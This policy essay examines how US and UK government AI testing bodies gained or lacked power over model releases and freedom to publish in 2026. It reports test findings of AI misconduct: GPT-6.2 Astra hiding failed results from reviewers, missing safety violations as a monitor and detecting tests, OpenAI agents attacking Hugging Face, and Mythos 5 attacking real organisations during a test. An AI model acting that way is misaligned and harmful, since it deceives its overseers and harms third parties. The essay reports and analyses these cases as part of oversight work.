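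The critics have a strong case that a gatekeeper now exists. The Commerce Department took two models off the market. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted customers because the administration wanted it to, and officials reportedly approved the lists of partners. In each case the government overrode a developer that wanted to offer a model more widely.

This is not really a licensing system, however, because an applicant for a licence normally knows what it has to prove, gets a decision and can challenge a refusal. Anthropic did not learn the specific reason for the June order, and the rules finished in August remain unpublished. The arrangement is in some ways harder on developers than the licence Altman proposed in 2023, because they cannot tell in advance what would satisfy the officials.

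This power went only partly to the security agencies. Under the order, the NSA decides whether a model's hacking ability passes the threshold for a voluntary process, but that decision does not itself block a release. The known interventions came from the Commerce Department and the White House, which also controls access through the National Cyber Director. The NSA may have supplied the evidence for some of these interventions, but nobody has shown that it did.

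There is also evidence that governments usually allow releases. Anthropic's models returned to customers within three weeks. Since the framework was finished, Anthropic has launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI has launched several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, despite that model's "Critical" cyber rating. No government is publicly known to have refused a release in that time. Officials may rarely find a reason to object, or companies may change their plans in private before an official has to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell which, because neither the rules nor the results are published.

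The 2026 cases therefore do not show that tests now decide what Americans can use. Power over releases has grown, but mostly among people who do not run the published tests. In the case of Fable 5, which has the best-known evidence, a single demonstration apparently had more influence than the results of months of work on safeguards.

### Why the UK institute cannot stop a release

The UK institute has no comparable power, and neither do the ministers it reports to. Parliament has never passed an act allowing the institute to demand a model or forbid its sale. Its staff can ask for access, advise developers and ministers, and publish what they find. They cannot order a developer to cooperate or fine it for refusing.

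In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI, and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. If British officials found a serious danger in a model, they might still have to ask its developer to withdraw it.

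Labour had promised to change this in its 2024 election manifesto, which pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would look for suitable legislation. No such law existed by December 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a regulator to license frontier developers, points to another promise the government made, in its response to its AI Opportunities Action Plan, to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one.

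A statutory institute would not necessarily have the power to block a release. An act could protect the institute from closure, as the bill on the US centre would do, while leaving developers free to ignore it. To give the institute that power, Parliament would have to require companies to hand over their models, say what kind of finding justifies a refusal, and set penalties. It would also have to deal with models that run on American servers and that British customers use over the internet.

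MPs returned to this question on 4 September, when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements, and how confident it was that developers' own tests before release were good enough. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

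That delicacy is understandable, because the institute's access depends on good relations with the companies and, since September, on the goodwill of the White House. Its staff are probably the people in Britain best able to explain what a law should require, but if they campaigned for one, they might lose some of the cooperation that makes their advice valuable.

### The measures of 12 October

The government's answer came partly in an announcement the day after news that Washington had relaxed its restrictions on British testing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. The other measures were mostly about defence:

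- The government would use frontier AI more widely to find weaknesses in its own systems, after two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand.
- It would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from new AI risks, including systems that evade human control.
- It would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
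- The National Cyber Security Centre and the institute would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents.

None of these measures gives the institute power over a release. The bill mainly covers organisations that might be attacked. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill toughens the rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital could therefore have new legal duties because of AI-assisted hacking, even though the AI's developer had none before launch.

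Narayan told the companies, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But his message about releases was an appeal, and it left each developer to judge whether its own controls were adequate. Sunak had wanted a public tester to check those judgments.

Reports of near misses could still help the institute's staff write new tests, because a developer's own incidents may reveal behaviour that never appeared in the institute's simulations. How much staff learn will depend on whether developers must report incidents or only the organisations that use their products must. The Cabinet Office left such details for later discussion with members of Parliament and experts.

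### The directors' letter of 29 November

Late in November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the prime minister a broader warning. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) raised the possibility that AI development is getting ahead of the methods for keeping it safe. Burnham read parts of the four-page letter to a committee of senior members of Parliament the next day, and the government published it that afternoon.

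The directors start from the fact that companies already use AI to build their next models. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they cite two figures, both from the companies themselves. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's increase is striking even though it is self-reported. OpenAI's figure is a price put on computer use, which does not show how much useful research it produced.

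The directors also write in the letter that if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, development may speed up and people may have less time to check each new model. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They add that nobody knows how to make sure a model always acts as its developers intend, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

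In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they conclude that AI may outgrow people's means of supervising and controlling it, and that this could cause serious harm, though they "remain highly uncertain" about it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes a stronger statement to the letter, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but this phrase is probably Burnham's. In Byrne's transcript, the prime minister says it himself after the quotation ends.

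The letter also includes results from the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. By Faisal's account, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it had to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. The written reasoning may have led the model to treat violations as harmless. It also suspected in 85% of runs that someone was testing it, which makes its good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

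A developer cannot fix problems like these in a day. OpenAI had launched the model on 17 November, 12 days before the date of the letter. The institute either reported the results before the launch, which went ahead anyway, or found them too late to affect it. In either case, it could not have ordered OpenAI to wait. The decision was OpenAI's, and the company may have had sound reasons to think its other safeguards were sufficient.

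The letter had a much clearer effect on the government. Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of the technology, and proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People can control AI systems, tell when something is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
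- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami in mid-December. Britain then takes over the group's presidency and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

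The principle of independent checks comes closest to giving testers a say over releases. It could allow people like the institute's staff to examine a company's safety case as well as its model. But even experts with full access cannot stop a launch unless a law or contract gives them that power. For now the government is "offering the expertise" of the institute to companies that want an independent evaluation, so its role remains voluntary, as it was in 2023.

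Burnham said that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, and that even they were becoming worried by the speed of development. If the leading developers would accept a binding rule, one of the main obstacles to Labour's old pledge would be smaller. But the developers might mean very different things by intervention, and each would have reason to prefer a rule that slowed its competitors more than itself.

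### Fixes but no veto

The 2025 repairs are enough for both institutes to meet the influence yardstick. The British evidence is somewhat broader because it includes repeated work on two companies' safeguards, while the best American example is two flaws in one product that was already on sale.

All the confirmed changes are to safeguards and security. Neither institute can point to a case in which a developer postponed a launch or withheld a model from the public because of what government testers found. The US centre may have contributed in private to the restrictions of June 2026, but the Commerce Department and the White House have not said so, and no published evidence shows that it did.

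Neither institute meets the higher standard, which is the power to overrule a developer. US officials outside the institute have used such a power, but they have not made clear what part testing played. Nobody in Britain has that power, and when the British institute's directors concluded that AI might advance beyond human control, the strongest step they could take was to write to the prime minister.

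## Publication and independence

A tester that cannot stop a release has few ways to put pressure on a developer, and publishing its results is one of the strongest. A private report goes to the developer and some officials, who may ignore it. Customers, investors, journalists and members of parliament can read a published report, so a developer that expects publication has a reason to fix any problems first. Publication also lets outsiders criticise the tester. They can dispute the American scoring of Chinese propaganda, or discount the Zero Energy results because of the setup error, only because the two bodies published their methods and mistakes.

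Each body depends on developers for access and on politicians for its existence, and either dependence could lead it to publish less. A developer that dislikes a report can withhold access to its next model. A minister can cut the budget, replace the director or tell the staff to stop publishing, and no statute protects either body from this. In the United States, the government applied the pressure that became public in 2026.

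### The American reports stop

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the US centre test new models before release. Rozen reported for Reuters that by the afternoon of 11 May the link to the announcement led to an error message. It later redirected to the centre's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the change, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. The agreements apparently survived, since two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

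A more serious restriction followed in June. The Wall Street Journal reported on the 9th that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the Journal's sources were unnamed, and Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, says there were several. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), citing the Journal, adds that the work moved into a classified process.

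The stated reason for the pause was weak by the autumn. The administration finished the framework that the order called for by 1 August, but on 8 November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials may think the order is not yet fully in effect, or the pause may have become permanent without an announcement.

The Standing credits the centre with a public record of more than 40 evaluations. That overstates the loss, because the centre had carried out that many but published detailed results from only a few, mostly on Chinese models. In November 2025, for example, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released that month, and judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American ones. The public therefore lost some reports it was used to getting, and the prospect of regular reports on American models, which had hardly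 begun to appear.

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, was one of the first politicians to object. On 30 June he wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign powers might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", which would allow it to withhold dangerous details.

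In a more pointed letter to Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Ro Khanna asked for the specific reasons why the department had removed the material on the testing agreements and why the centre's reports had been blocked (the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published the text). He was most concerned about China. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line, but Khanna cited reports that it had dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. If those reports are right, the pause also stopped work that the administration had ordered.

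The centre still released some work during the pause. In July it published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK institute, and in the autumn it issued guidance on handling incidents and measuring uplift. It can evidently still publish methods and at least some results on a Chinese model, but it has stopped publishing results on American models.

### A framework that only companies have read

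The White House also kept secret the text of its August framework for early access to powerful models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that Executive Order 14409 classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. A White House official told Axios that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

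Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with invited companies, including Nvidia. Uninvited firms learned nothing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and American allies could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify for early access. Seven weeks later Britain learned that the White House wanted British testers to wait.

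The public cannot read the framework, which is supposed to contain nondisclosure rules for the government's access to unreleased models. This matters for the government testers' independence because the rules may determine what testers can tell the public about a model.

Critics with very different views of regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote in a post that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that a left-right coalition wanted the text published and that the White House had largely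 left open-source developers out of the preview.

Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Participation is voluntary, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies that officials had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. The government would then see fewer models before release. Semafor's sources also said officials had told companies of plans for a public event to promote the framework.

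### The lawsuit

On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, an American nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal agencies for the framework and related records. The Act gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The nonprofit sued on 1 September.

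Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes the fullest case against the secrecy. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company excluded from early access cannot find out why. It also compares the government with the private sector. On 26 August, within about six weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page report on how the attack happened. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. Researchers trying to prevent another attack could read both reports, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tests for such behaviour. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

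The comparison is persuasive but slightly unfair. OpenAI was explaining a past attack that its victim knew about, while the framework deals with models nobody outside the company has used.

In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, one of them Kratsios. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld everything it had found, 30 records with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

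- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, the only record the government offered on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, about which "trusted partners" officials had cleared to use a model before its release

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists. It also claimed an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement, although an agreement to narrow a request does not necessarily commit the government to releasing the records.

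The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, when he or she treated the framework as unclassified. The exemption the government used for the framework covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or part of it may repeat classified details of the benchmark. If only part of it is classified, they could probably black out those details and release the rest, but the office said it could not separate out any part.

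In the index, the messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September. The first came the day before OpenAI confirmed that it would offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations. Officials were therefore clearing individual customers more than a month before they finished the framework meant to govern this, and they continued afterwards.

### Reasons to keep results private

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. Attackers could copy the method from a detailed report on how a model broke into a network. Foreign spies could learn which company to steal from by reading that its unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking. If a developer knew the exact threshold for extra scrutiny, it could train or present a model to score just below it. Companies may also show testers more if they trust the testers to keep trade secrets.

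Most of these reasons apply to methods, thresholds and unreleased models. They are much weaker for a model that is already on sale, since an attacker can try it directly. Testers can also publish a result without revealing how they got it. The UK institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 16 for the next best model (AppSec Adventures, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). Those figures give an attacker little help, but a bank can use them to decide how urgently to improve its defences.

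### The line to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. The sources wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but replied that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks.

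Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the agency that the hope for such institutions is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts can serve the public. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it could benefit from both. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may well prefer being tested by a technical body with clear methods to negotiating with whichever officials have influence with the president.

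Britain's experience suggests that a testing institute can be close to a country's leader and still publish. Ian Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister when he ran the taskforce, and Transformer noted in July 2026 that Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute published throughout. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and came after an order to stop publishing. If a White House official telephones to ask for a change to a report, Congress may never learn who asked or why.

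### What Britain publishes and what it keeps private

The UK institute publishes far more, but it also withholds a lot. It names the model in some reports, as it did for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its Frontier AI Trends Report does not name models or companies. It does not publish the details of its most sensitive tests, and it gives developers fuller reports in private, as it did with OpenAI in 2025. Some results also stay unpublished for months. When it published its measurements of two Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, it cited internal tests from 2025 for comparison.

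It is less clear how much say a developer has over what the institute publishes. Anthropic has announced its terms for METR's reports, but for the institute the best available evidence is what it has published. In late September 2026 it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra was unusually prone to tampering. Six weeks later OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra to test before launch, so the institute did not lose its access over an unwelcome report.

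Anthropic's behaviour is harder to interpret. The company withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute four weeks after the institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during a test. The White House's request is a better explanation than retaliation, although retaliation would fit the dates. Anthropic published its own study of the incident in October, and the disclosure embarrassed the institute at least as much as it did the company.

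The timing of the British reports makes them less useful to the public. The results on Zero Energy appeared about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so the first customers had to decide whether to use the model before seeing them. A delay protects the developer's launch plans and gives it time to fix flaws, but publication then puts pressure on the developer mainly over its next release.

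Ministers also have some influence. They ruled out work on bias in 2025, which restricts what the institute can find. The government published the directors' warning about human control in November, but that warning supported the international agreement Andy Burnham wanted. A result that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious flaw in a model they were about to adopt across public services, would be a harder test of the institute's freedom.

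### The same model in London and Washington

The two governments' testers can be compared on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because both seem to have examined at least one of the models. Transformer reports that Chris Fall, then the centre's director, was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before the Commerce Department's order took it offline. The centre's findings apparently had little influence on that decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle between the president's advisers.

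Americans who wanted to know what the testers had found had to rely on British work. Anthropic's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model, lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern. The UK institute later published a detailed account of what Mythos 5 did during the July incident. The US centre has not published its findings on these models, even though its parent department considered one of them dangerous enough to cut off customers worldwide.

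Transformer takes the system cards as a sign that the British are better at finding flaws. That may be right, but the centre could also have reported its findings through classified channels, or Anthropic and OpenAI could have left them out of the cards. News of the order to stop publishing broke on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, so outsiders had little chance to read the centre's own account.

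They could learn much more about Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in the same month as the model and warned that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The testers also checked whether models could exploit a flaw to take full control of a program. Kimi K3 never did, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Khanna quoted another finding, that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to hack.

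Both governments thus published reports on the Chinese model within weeks, while only the British published reports on the American models. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Moonshot was about to let anyone download Kimi K3 and defenders needed the information quickly. But the results also suited an administration that wants to show American models in the lead.

### Staff from the companies they test

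Both bodies have recruited senior staff from companies whose models they examine, including OpenAI. Former employees of these companies may own shares whose value depends partly on a successful launch, and testers may hope to work for one of the companies later. A tester may also judge a former employer's rival too harshly.

General rules for public servants partly address conflicts of interest. British civil servants must declare relevant private interests, and those who leave may need permission to take a new job, sometimes with a waiting period. In the United States, it is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they know they have a financial interest, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A researcher who still holds OpenAI shares would therefore normally have to sell them or stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models.

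These rules address shareholdings better than friendships or career hopes. A stricter rule, such as a ban on anyone who recently worked at a frontier company, would exclude many of the people who know how to test the models. If Collin Burns's past at Anthropic was the reason for his removal, as Transformer suggests, a rule meant to protect independence could also give politicians an excuse to choose testers by their former employer.

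### The verdict on independence

The UK institute mostly meets the independence standard. It has published unwelcome results about companies it depends on, and OpenAI has continued to give it models. It falls somewhat short because ministers excluded bias from its work, which took away some of its freedom to choose its tests.

The US centre has not met this standard since June 2026, when administration officials stopped it from publishing its reviews of American models. The pause continued after the work used to justify it had ended. There is no public evidence for some critics' fear that findings have been altered, but outsiders cannot check while the reports remain unpublished.
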